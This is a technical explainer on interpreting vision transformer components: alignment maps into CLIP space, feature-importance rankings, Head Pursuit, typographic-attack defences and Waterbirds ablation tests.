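The cancellation works because the two heads vary together. If the first added $(a, 0)$ and the second $(b, 0)$, with $a$ and $b$ independent, the second coordinates would sum to $0.87(a - b)$ under the 60° rotations, and the loss would rise. So the data determine the maps well only for components that vary independently. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that many components encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. The data determine the maps for these components least well.

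The penalty does prevent a cruder error, in which one map doubles its head's contribution and the other sends its head's contribution to zero. The sum would stay the same, but the second head would have no description.

Separate maps can also extract information that the model's own output doesn't contain. If one head adds $(a, 0)$ and another adds $(-a, 0)$, the two cancel and $a$ has no direct effect on the image representation. But if the second head's map reverses its sign, the translated sum is $(2a, 0)$. This map is orthogonal, so it incurs no penalty, and it reduces the loss if CLIP's representation contains $a$. Both heads then appear to contribute $a$, although the model's output lacks it. A single shared map can't do this, because it maps a sum of zero to zero. Under CompAlign, a phrase such as "red" can also correspond to 66 different directions in DeiT's space, one for each map.

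### The comparison on DeiT

DeiT allows a partial check on the translated descriptions because its final layer has a direction for each ImageNet class. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on every component with these 1,000 class vectors as the pool, and used the top ten classes as each component's reference description. They translated the contributions, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the class names, and counted exact matches between the two lists of ten.

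| Method | Average share of exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One shared map, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Ten names drawn at random from 1,000 would match 0.1 of the ten reference names on average, or 1%. CompAlign matches 1.85 names, more than 18 times as many, so the translated descriptions carry some information about the components.

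Random drawing may be too weak a baseline. TextSpan could favour certain classes for almost any component because ImageNet has many images that vary along the directions of those classes. Comparing each translated list with the reference list of a different component would show how much of the 18.5% is specific to the matching component.

The published example is a component whose reference list is mostly furniture and rooms: wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub and dining table. CompAlign's list has three exact matches (bathtub, dining table and shoji screen) and three entries that fit the theme (filing cabinet, bakery and bookstore). The other four are snorkel, red wolf, Norwich Terrier and gyromitra (a mushroom). Someone with only CompAlign's list might guess the indoor theme but could not tell which four names to ignore.

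Some of the four fifths that don't match are near misses like "filing cabinet", which an exact count treats as errors. TextSpan makes these more likely, because a slight change in direction can put a neighbouring class first, and every later choice depends on what the earlier ones removed. Other mismatches would occur even with a perfect map, because DeiT's vector for a class is whatever best separates that class from the other 999, while CLIP's vector for its name reflects how people use the words in captions. The remaining mismatches are real errors in the maps, but their share can't be determined from the table. Running CompAlign on CLIP's own components would help separate these causes, because we know that every map should then leave its input unchanged.

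It is also unclear which part of CompAlign produces the improvement. The shared map was trained without the penalty, so the table has no result for a single orthogonal map. Such a map would satisfy both norm conditions as well as 66 separate maps do, and it couldn't rotate the components relative to one another. The lower cosine distances are weak evidence for separate maps, because the separate maps' greater flexibility alone could explain them. They can use about 8,400 numbers per image (64 for each head and 768 for each other term), compared with 768 for the shared map.

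Adding the penalty lowers the cosine distance from 0.18 to 0.17, which is odd because a penalty can't improve the fit to the training images at the true minimum of the loss. Perhaps the single pass of training stopped well short of the minimum and the penalty helped training get closer to it. Even a distance of 0.17 corresponds to an average angle of about 34° between the translated sum and CLIP's representation. Reproducing whatever all CLIP image vectors have in common also lowers this distance.

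This check covers only DeiT and only the names of ImageNet classes. It doesn't test whether the phrases needed to describe features, such as "striped pattern" or "red color", end up in the right place. DINO and DINOv2 were trained without a classifier, so they have no equivalent reference list. A description of a single component in any of these models is best treated as a hypothesis to test by other means, such as retrieval in the model's own space.

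### Describing components with the model's own classes

For supervised models, one can avoid translation altogether and describe components using the class vectors. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, multiply a token's vector $x$ at any layer by the matrix $E$ whose rows are the class vectors:

$$p = E\,x$$

The result is a score for every class. The model itself computes these scores only for the class token after the last layer. Applying the same multiplication to a component's direct contribution gives the amount that the component adds to each class score. This requires no training, so no learned map can distort the result.

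Vilas and colleagues tested seven supervised vision transformers, mostly on ImageNet images with outlined objects, using five images per class. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class scored highest for 60.7% of the patch tokens, even though training never applied $E$ to patch tokens. Blocking attention between different patches reduced this to 0.12%, while blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference, so patch tokens get their class information from one another. Background patches also developed class information, though later and less often than object patches (56.2% against 71.9% in the last layer).

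In most of the models, MLP blocks made strong class-specific changes that peaked just before the last layer, while attention layers made weaker changes that started earlier and affected more tokens. The model that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token was an exception to several of these patterns.

For comparison, they trained a linear classifier for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some layers, these classifiers were more accurate than multiplying by $E$. But their scores did not significantly predict which tokens the model's decision depended on, while the scores from $E$ did. CompAlign's maps are also trained, so they may capture information that the model does not use.

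This approach can describe components only in terms of ImageNet classes. The list of furniture and rooms could describe a component that encodes furniture, indoor scenes or straight edges, and no ImageNet class could distinguish these possibilities. Like the reference lists for DeiT, the approach is available only for models trained as classifiers.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest a way to combine the class vectors with CLIP's wider vocabulary, but leave it for future work. It involves finding a matrix $A$ such that $E \approx TA$, where the rows of $T$ are CLIP's text vectors for the class names. Translating a contribution $c$ as $Ac$ would then keep its effect on every class score, because $T(Ac) \approx Ec$, and would also give other phrases directions in the model's space. This would need no images and only one map for all components. Since the map would again depend only on class names,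 it might be as weak on colours and textures as the map they trained on labels.

### Text encoders for DINOv2 and DINOv3

Researchers have also connected self-supervised models to text for practical purposes, such as labelling regions of an image with arbitrary words. In *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues trained a text encoder to match a frozen DINOv2. They joined the class token to the average of the patch tokens so the text would match local details as well as the whole image. *DINOv3* (2025) uses the same method for DINOv2's successor, with two new transformer layers between the frozen model and the shared text space.

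Those extra layers make the result less useful for describing components. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) explains that they consist of self-attention blocks that process all the tokens together before projecting them into the text space. The contributions of DINOv3's own heads therefore no longer add up to the vector that is matched with the text encoder's output. RepDecompose could decompose the extended network, but the new layers would also be components, and they may account for much of the connection between images and words.

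More recent systems keep this design. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on the text-aligned DINOv3 to label image regions. *TDDN* (2026), a paper on understanding visual puzzles, trains separate attention blocks on top of frozen DINOv3 features and a frozen language model. *Enhancing Vision Foundation Models via Multimodal Continual Pre-Training* (2025) instead continues training DINOv2 itself on images and text. Descriptions of the resulting components would apply to the new model, but not necessarily to the original self-supervised one.

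None of these methods describes individual components. Ding and colleagues work inside DINO, but at the level of transcoder units. They use BERTScore, which compares two pieces of text, to measure how close each unit's label is to an icon's abstract concept. This step therefore doesn't require translating DINO's vectors into CLIP space, but it depends on the labels being accurate.

The closest approach to a text description of DINOv2's heads is Talk2DINO, which Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, developed for labelling image regions. It leaves both models frozen and maps CLIP's text vectors into the space of DINOv2's patch tokens:

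$$\psi(t) = W_b^{\top} \tanh\left(W_a^{\top} t + b_a\right) + b_b$$

They trained this map on about 80,000 captioned images. For each head in the last layer, they averaged DINOv2's final patch vectors, weighted by the class token's attention to each patch in that head. They then computed the cosine similarity between each head's average and $\psi(t)$, and trained on the head that best matched the caption.

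This gives every head a score for every phrase, but the score describes the part of the image the head attends to. The calculation doesn't use the head's values, which determine what the head adds to the class token. Two heads with identical attention patterns would get identical scores even if one passed on information about colour and the other about shape.

Talk2DINO could still be used to describe contributions, because its only nonlinear step is on the text side. It maps each phrase to one fixed direction $\psi(t)$ in DINOv2's space. If a patch token's final vector is a sum of contributions, its dot product with $\psi(t)$ is exactly the sum of their dot products with $\psi(t)$. All components share the same direction for "red", which would avoid the opposing rotations that CompAlign permits. But Barsellotti and colleagues trained the directions on averages of patch tokens, so the directions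 may not mean the same thing for the class token.

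## Ranking components by importance for a feature

The phrase lists for CLIP's heads showed that features and components don't pair up one to one. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the same problem in models other than CLIP, where a component may encode several features and encoding a single feature may take several components. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responds strongly to any feature, but groups of components can encode a feature well.

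Each component gets an importance score for each feature. An engineer who wants to remove information about backgrounds can sort the components by their location score and take the top three or ten, without deciding which ones count as location heads.

### The correlation score

A short list of phrases, the instantiations, stands for each feature. For pattern, the list is "spotted pattern", "striped pattern", "polka dot pattern", "plain pattern" and "checkered pattern". The score for component $i$ and feature $p$ takes five steps:

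1. Convert the phrases into vectors with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Orthogonalise the vectors, which means replacing them with perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that span the same space. Otherwise "spotted" and "polka dot" would count nearly the same direction twice.
3. For every image, take the dot product of each $b_j$ with the component's contribution and with the whole image representation. (For models other than CLIP, alignment maps first carry both into CLIP space.)
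4. For each $b_j$, compute the correlation between these two numbers across images.
5. Average the $k$ correlations.

In symbols, with $\tilde{c}_i(x)$ for the component's contribution to image $x$ in CLIP space and $\tilde{z}(x)$ for the sum of all the contributions,

$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}_x\big(b_j \cdot \tilde{c}_i(x),\; b_j \cdot \tilde{z}(x)\big)$$

Correlation is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Balasubramanian and colleagues compute it over ImageNet's validation images.

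The table shows an example with four images and one direction. The last row contains everything that A and B don't supply, so the bottom three rows add up to the first.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Component A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Component B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Everything else | −3.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.56 |

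Component A supplies only a tenth of each value, but its correlation with the whole is 1 because its contribution rises in proportion to the whole. Component B contributes much more, but its contributions are high for both the image with the lowest value and the image with the highest, so its correlation with the whole is 0.

The score measures whether a component varies together with the whole representation along the feature's directions, not how much the component adds. This matters when someone removes components by rank. In this example, A has a perfect score but is almost dispensable, since mean-ablating it changes the whole from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1.15, 2.05, 2.95, 3.85 and leaves the images in the same order. B has a score of 0, but mean-ablating it changes the whole to −0.5, 3.5, 4.5, 2.5, which drops image 4 from first place to third.

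Dividing the covariance by the variance of the whole would account for size and give shares that add up to 1 over all components: 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for the rest. B would still score 0 because, on average, the other components offset what it adds. No single number measures both how closely a component agrees with the final representation and what would happen without it.

A score slightly above 0 is also weak evidence that a component is important. The sum includes the component, so the two correlate even if the component is unrelated to all the others. If $n$ components are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the sum, which is about 0.12 for DeiT's 66 components.

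### The choice of axes

Because the score is an average over axes, it depends on the method used to orthogonalise the phrase vectors, which the published pseudocode does not specify. The common Gram–Schmidt method leaves the first vector unchanged and keeps only the part of each later vector that is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the order of the phrases affects the score.

The order of the phrases can change a component's score even when the phrases, images and component stay the same. Suppose "striped" has the direction (1, 0) and "spotted" has the direction (1, 1). On four images, the whole representation is (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the component's vectors have the same first coordinates but second coordinates of opposite sign. With "striped" first, the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correlations are 1 and −1, and the score is 0. With "spotted" first, the axes lie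 along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both correlations are 0.6, and the score is 0.6.

CLIP's text vectors have a large part in common, which contributes to the modality gap, and Gram–Schmidt would leave all of it in the first axis. For any feature, one of the four to seven axes would then partly measure a direction that has little to do with the feature. Subtracting the average text vector first, as *From Weights to Concepts* does for its descriptions, would reduce this effect.

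### Two orderings and the score gap

The scores form a table with a row for each component and a column for each feature. Sorting a column gives a component ordering, which ranks the components by importance for one feature. Sorting a row gives a feature ordering, which ranks the features by importance for one component. In this invented example, component P comes first for location, and location also comes first for P:

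| Component | Location | Animal | Colour | Score gap for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

P would be a poor choice for changing how a model handles location alone, because it is nearly as important for animals. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore select specific components by their score gap:

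$$g_{i,p} = \min_{p' \neq p}\,\big(s_{i,p} - s_{i,p'}\big)$$

The gap is the component's score for the wanted feature minus its highest score for any other feature. Q has the largest gap for location, although P has the higher score. The researchers use this gap to choose components to ablate on Waterbirds and to find images that resemble a reference image in one respect.

For the image search, the researchers add up the contributions of the components with the largest gaps and compare these sums between images. For a reference picture of a leopard-print handbag, the components for pattern retrieve leopards, while those for fabric retrieve other bags made of similar glossy material. They compare the images in the model's own space, so the alignment maps affect only the choice of components. This supports the claim that the components themselves are specialised. But the researchers tuned the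 number of components for each picture (about three for the smaller models and nine for Swin and MaxViT), so the examples don't show how often the search succeeds.

The gap also depends on which other features are on the list. Adding "habitat" would shrink the gap for location towards zero for every component, including Q, because the scores for habitat would closely follow those for location.

### Validation against CLIP's judgement

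As a first check, Balasubramanian and colleagues sorted DeiT's components by their score for location and used them three at a time to retrieve images for "forest" and "beach". The images became less relevant as the score fell, but a large fraction of the components could retrieve relevant ones, which a single "location" label would not have shown.

The quantitative check compares the rankings with a reference score. For a phrase such as "striped pattern", each image has two cosines, one between the phrase and the component's translated contribution to the image, and one between the phrase and CLIP's own representation of the image. The correlation between the two across images is high if the component picks out the same images as CLIP. The reference score is the average of this correlation over the feature's phrases.

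They compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces scores with ranks before computing the correlation. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping the top two of four components, for example, gives 0.8. The results for component orderings were:

| Feature | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 | Swin | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.751 | 0.795 | 0.872 |
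| Texture | 0.563 | 0.657 | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| Animal | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| Person | 0.596 | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Location | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.901 |
| Pattern | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.597 | 0.760 | 0.803 |
| Shape | 0.764 | 0.706 | 0.510 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Average | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.703 | 0.801 | 0.849 |

Animal and location have the two highest values in every model. Texture is lowest in DeiT, DINO and Swin, and shape is lowest in DINOv2 and MaxViT. The higher averages for Swin and MaxViT may partly reflect that they have more than twice as many components as the other models. A long list with many clearly irrelevant components is easier to rank than a short list of similar ones.

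Feature orderings agree less well with the reference in four of the five models. The averages are 0.531 for DeiT, 0.714 for DINO, 0.716 for DINOv2, 0.628 for Swin and 0.681 for MaxViT. This affects the score gap because it compares a component's scores for different features, which is the comparison with weaker support.

The reference isn't independent of the score it is meant to check, because both use the same translated contributions and phrases. The importance score also replaces CLIP's representation with the sum of the translated contributions, and training the alignment maps brings the two close together. If the alignment were perfect, the two scores would differ only in small ways, such as the orthogonalisation and the use of cosines instead of dot products. So the rank correlations partly measure how much these details and the remaining alignment error change the order.

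If an alignment map turned a shape component's output towards texture phrases, both of the component's texture scores would rise, and this would count as agreement in the validation. The validation also can't show that the model depends on the highly ranked components. Applying it to CLIP itself would help interpret the numbers, because CLIP needs no alignment maps, so any disagreement would come from the details of the formula.

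### The influence of the phrases

Balasubramanian and colleagues say they arbitrarily chose the phrases that instantiate each feature. Each of the eight features has four to seven phrases, though the eighth, fabric, is missing from the validation table. Colour has blue, green, red, yellow, black and white. Shape has only "triangular shape", "rectangular shape", "circular shape" and "octagon".

Some lists would pick out overlapping sets of ImageNet photographs. The phrases for person include "face", "head" and "legs", which dogs have too. "Furry texture" is one of the seven texture phrases, and most furry things in ImageNet are animals, so a component that responds to fur could rank highly for both texture and animal without encoding texture in general.

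The published rankings use one list per feature, so they don't show how much a ranking depends on the wording. An easy test would be to split each list in half and rank the components separately with each half. If the top ten components for texture were different for "furry" and "spiky" than for "smooth" and "glossy", the ranking would apply to particular textures rather than to the feature as a whole.

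### Variance explained by a list of words

*Head Pursuit*, which used matching pursuit to describe heads of the language model Mistral-7B, also ranks heads for a chosen concept. Basile and colleagues list words for the concept, such as colour names, and restrict the dictionary to the vectors for those words. They then run matching pursuit on each head, typically for 50 steps, and rank the heads by the share of each head's variance that the reconstruction explains.

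This score measures how much of a head's own variation concerns the concept. If components A and B in the earlier example varied only along the colour direction, a colour dictionary would explain all the variance of both. Both would score 1 and rank equally, even though B doesn't correlate with the whole representation. A head that strongly affects colour but also encodes five other things would rank lower.

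Basile and colleagues tested the rankings by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, they used country names to select heads. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country, while performance on other questions fell more slowly. As a baseline, they selected heads using the logit lens, which projects a head's output directly onto the vectors for output words. Reversing those heads lowered performance equally on both kinds of question.

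They then applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a language model that receives images as tokens from a separate image encoder. They used each dataset's class names as the word list. The table shows accuracy after reversing 32 heads, as a share of the original accuracy. The random baseline is the median over ten sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Dataset | Images | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
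|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB | traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 | aerial scenes | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| DTD | textures | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Reversing the heads that Head Pursuit selects clearly lowers accuracy more than reversing random heads, though on satellite images even reversing random heads lowers it by a quarter. Head Pursuit's advantage over the logit lens is large for textures and small for digits. The advantage for digits is larger when only eight heads are reversed, with accuracy on MNIST falling to 0.69 for Head Pursuit and staying at 1.00 for the logit lens. Reversing eight heads selected by Head Pursuit doesn't change accuracy on textures, so texture information may be spread over more heads.

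The ranking can also be used to control captions. Reversing the top eight colour heads reduced the number of colour words to 27% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 96%. Multiplying the output of the top 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words to 2.4 times the original.

These heads are in LLaVA's language model, not in its image encoder. LLaVA may still have access to the colours when its captions contain no colour words, because the heads may only control which words it produces. The same formula could rank the heads of CLIP's image encoder if CLIP's text vectors replaced the word vectors, but the LLaVA results don't show how well this would work.

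The word list matters here too. Basile and colleagues name incomplete or noisy lists as a limitation. They encountered this problem with Google's Gemma 3, which splits some sentiment words into several tokens, so the method could select heads that specialise in single letters. They avoided this by using only words that form a single token.

### Differences between class scores

A third approach ranks heads by their effect on a particular decision. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, score each head of CLIP's image encoder by how much it favours one class over another:

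$$V^{l,h} = c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} \cdot t_y - c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} \cdot t_{\bar{y}}$$

Here $t_y$ is the text vector of the chosen class and $t_{\bar{y}}$ is the text vector of its rival, which is the second most probable class when there are more than two. If a head's output has a dot product of 0.30 with "waterbird" and 0.10 with "landbird", the head's score is 0.20. For each image, Yeo and colleagues then give the head with the highest score a 1 and every other head a 0. A head's average over the dataset is the share of images for which it is the largest contributor.

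This measure depends on the size of a head's contribution, so a head like A, whose contribution follows the whole closely but is small, would score 0. A head that adds the same vector to every image could rank first for every image, although it doesn't help tell them apart. The winner-takes-all step also exaggerates small differences. If one head scored 0.20 on every image and another 0.19, their final scores would be 1 and 0.

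A head can score highly by encoding either the bird or the background, since both can push CLIP towards "waterbird". Yeo and colleagues separate the two with images in which they conflict, such as a waterbird on land. They compare each head's share on the images that CLIP gets wrong with its share on those it gets right. They take heads with a larger share on the errors to be sources of the misleading background information, and those with a larger share on the correct answers to be sources of information about the bird. The method uses labels for the bird and the background instead of phrase lists, and about 20% of the available labels were enough to find the best heads.

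The ranking of heads depends on the task. When Yeo and colleagues changed the task from naming the bird to naming the background, a different head ranked first, and ablating it harmed background recognition much more than ablating the heads from the first ranking. They conclude that the heads from the first ranking link backgrounds with bird classes rather than simply encoding backgrounds. But they consider their selection method probably suboptimal and did not tune its threshold.

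### Gradient attribution for text in images

CLIP can read words in photographs, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. For example, it may classify a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the picture. Defending against such attacks requires ranking heads by their importance for one feature, rendered text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ranks them based on which parts of an image each head uses.

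They paste text onto images at known positions and choose a direction $u$ in the head's output space. Let $V_j$ be the dot product of $u$ with the value vector of patch $j$, and $A_j$ the attention that the class token gives to that patch. The head's output along $u$ is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. If $s_j$ is the patch's raw attention score before softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

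This gradient is positive if more attention to the patch would increase the output along $u$. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2, 0 and 1.5. Then $F$ is 1.3 and the gradients are 0.35, −0.39 and 0.04. If the first patch contains the text and negative gradients count as zero, the average gradient is 0.35 on text and 0.04/2 = 0.02 elsewhere. The head's text attribution score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages, 0.35/0.37, or about 0.95.

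Liu and colleagues average the scores over random directions $u$, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, so they don't need the learned dictionary that choosing $u$ would normally require. The procedure uses 1,280 images and runs in under a minute on one GPU for any of the five CLIP models they tested. The accuracies varied little across four random seeds.

A ranking also needs a cut-off. One method is to select the heads whose score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for their layer. In ViT-H/14, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 selected 24, 15 and 4 heads respectively. Suppressing 24 heads raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 53.4% to 75.9%, and suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3%, so the exact cut-off hardly matters in that range. Suppressing only four heads helped less, raising accuracy to 66.5%.

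This method works only for features you can paste into a known part of an image. Colour and location have no such region, so the method can't replace phrase-based scores for every feature.

### Rankings compared with measured causal effects

None of these scores directly measures what happens when a component stops working. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measured this for individual heads in the late layers of CLIP. They suppressed one head at a time by moving all of the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself. A head's causal effect is the resulting gain in accuracy at naming the object in images with misleading text. They then ranked the heads by causal effect and compared this ranking with several others that don't use causal effects.

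Two of the rankings use the text attribution score, but with directions from a sparse dictionary. One uses a separate dictionary for each head, and the other uses a dictionary shared by all the heads in a layer. A third ranking uses the gradients without a dictionary.

The remaining two use the Clarity Score, which requires no pasted text. A dictionary unit's score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the images that activate the unit most. A unit for text scores lower than a unit for cats because it activates on book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little in common besides text. Heads with low average scores may therefore encode text.

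| Ranking | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, dictionary per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Gradients without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Text attribution, dictionary per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution, shared dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations with the measured effects. All five rankings give some information about which heads matter, but they are much less accurate for the larger model. The best Clarity Score ranking identified 83% of the top quarter of heads in ViT-B/16 and 46% in ViT-H/14, where a random choice would find 25%. Redundancy may explain the difference. If several heads in ViT-H/14 pass on the same text, suppressing one changes little, which makes the measured effects of single heads harder to predict.

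The results for groups of heads fit this explanation. In ViT-B/16, suppressing the heads chosen by the best Clarity Score ranking raised accuracy by 19.1 points, more than with either text attribution ranking. In ViT-H/14, text attribution with a shared dictionary gave the largest gain, 17.6 points compared with 14.9 for the Clarity Score, although it correlated less with the effects of single heads. Ranking heads individually doesn't account for overlap between them, so the best individual heads may not form the best group.

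The comparison did not include the correlation score of Balasubramanian and colleagues, and it covers only one feature in one family of models. It still indicates how far a plausible ranking can be from the causal order. The gap could be wider for a score based on direct contributions, because suppressing a head also changes the input to later layers.

A ranking can also predict causal effects even when the feature is misnamed. Liu and colleagues replaced the pasted words with scrambled characters and got almost the same text attribution ranking in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads therefore seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, even a blank or solid strip along the edge of the image gave a ranking that correlated at about 0.55 with the causal effects, nearly as high as with real words,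 so some of this model's "text" heads may respond to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, strips without text gave a correlation of at most 0.175.

The Clarity Score has a different weakness, which appeared when every image used for scoring contained one of the same five words. Its correlation with the causal effects fell to 0.166 in ViT-B/16 and to zero in ViT-H/14. CLIP represents images with the same word as similar, so the images for text units no longer looked scattered. Measuring the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, restored the correlations to 0.592 and 0.284.

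## Testing a proposed role by intervention

A list of phrases supports a claim about a head's role only if several assumptions hold. For a head whose phrases are mostly places, the argument runs as follows:

1. The phrases capture most of the variance in the head's output.
2. This variance reaches the image representation without other components cancelling it.
3. The model uses it as information about places.
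4. Removing it harms judgments about places more than other judgments.

TextSpan's own test supports the claim about variance, since CLIP loses little accuracy with 60 phrases per head. But the labels are based on five phrases, which explain at most about half the variance of an average late head, so a head labelled "locations" could vary mostly with something else. Every direct contribution reaches the output as a term in the final sum, and CLIP loses most of its accuracy without its last four attention layers. But that result covers 64 heads at once, and two of them could still cancel each other.

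The remaining two assumptions are about what the model does with the information, and a description of the component isn't enough to test them. The usual test is to remove the component and see which of the model's answers change.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset places photographed birds on new backgrounds of water or land. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, regardless of background. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background. If CLIP uses location heads to label birds, replacing those heads' contributions with their averages should improve accuracy on the mismatched images.

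Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists by hand, marked the heads that seemed to encode geographic location or type of place, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
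| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L/14, removing the location heads adds 25.2 points, but the luckiest random set adds 10 by itself. A test with only two answers makes such luck fairly easy. Landbirds on water are the worst group in the base and large models, so any change that tips CLIP towards answering "landbird" raises the score, whether or not it has anything to do with backgrounds. The accuracies for all four groups help to rule this out for the location heads:

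| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 37 → 18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 37 → 18 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 29 → 15 |

The background gap is the accuracy on a bird's usual background minus the accuracy on the wrong one, averaged over the two kinds of bird. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the wrong background improves for both kinds, while accuracy on the usual background hardly changes. Biasing the model towards one answer would have raised accuracy on the wrong background for one kind of bird and lowered it for the other.

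Worst-group accuracy rose by only 6.1 points in ViT-H/14, but the last column shows that the ablation halved the background gap in this model, as it did in the other two. Worst-group accuracy had much less room to improve in ViT-H/14 because the model recognises only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water. If the background stopped mattering and average accuracy on waterbirds stayed the same, both waterbird groups would be at 53.5%. The background gap is the better measure of whether the heads carry background information. The paper gives no group accuracies for the random ablations, so it is unclear how much they would have narrowed the gap.

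About half of the gap remains after the ablation, so either other components also supply background information or some location heads were not labeled as such.

### The same test on other models

Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, leaving out background pictures that already contained birds. They used their score gap to select the ten components in each model that were most specific to location and not to birds, and replaced their contributions with averages over Waterbirds. The results, again in percent, were:

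| Model | Worst group | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
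| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 17.8 → 12.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every model. The effects were smaller in Swin and MaxViT, perhaps partly because ten components are about 7% of the total in those models, compared with 15% in DeiT or DINO.

The ablation lowered accuracy on birds in their usual habitat most in CLIP, by 10.6 points for waterbirds on water and 9.1 for landbirds on land. Whether the ablation is worthwhile depends on how often birds appear outside their usual habitat. If 95% of birds were in their usual habitat and waterbirds and landbirds were equally common, it would lower CLIP's accuracy from about 91% to 83%. This loss is some evidence that the components carry background information, because removing a cue that is usually right should lower accuracy, but removing information about the birds themselves would lower it too.

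The study reports no control in which randomly chosen components are ablated. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated random sets of components in CLIP's ViT-B/16, the best set gained 6.7 points, close to the 8.2 points for DeiT and more than the gains for Swin, MaxViT and DINOv2. Random ablations may behave differently in those models, but without a control we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right components.

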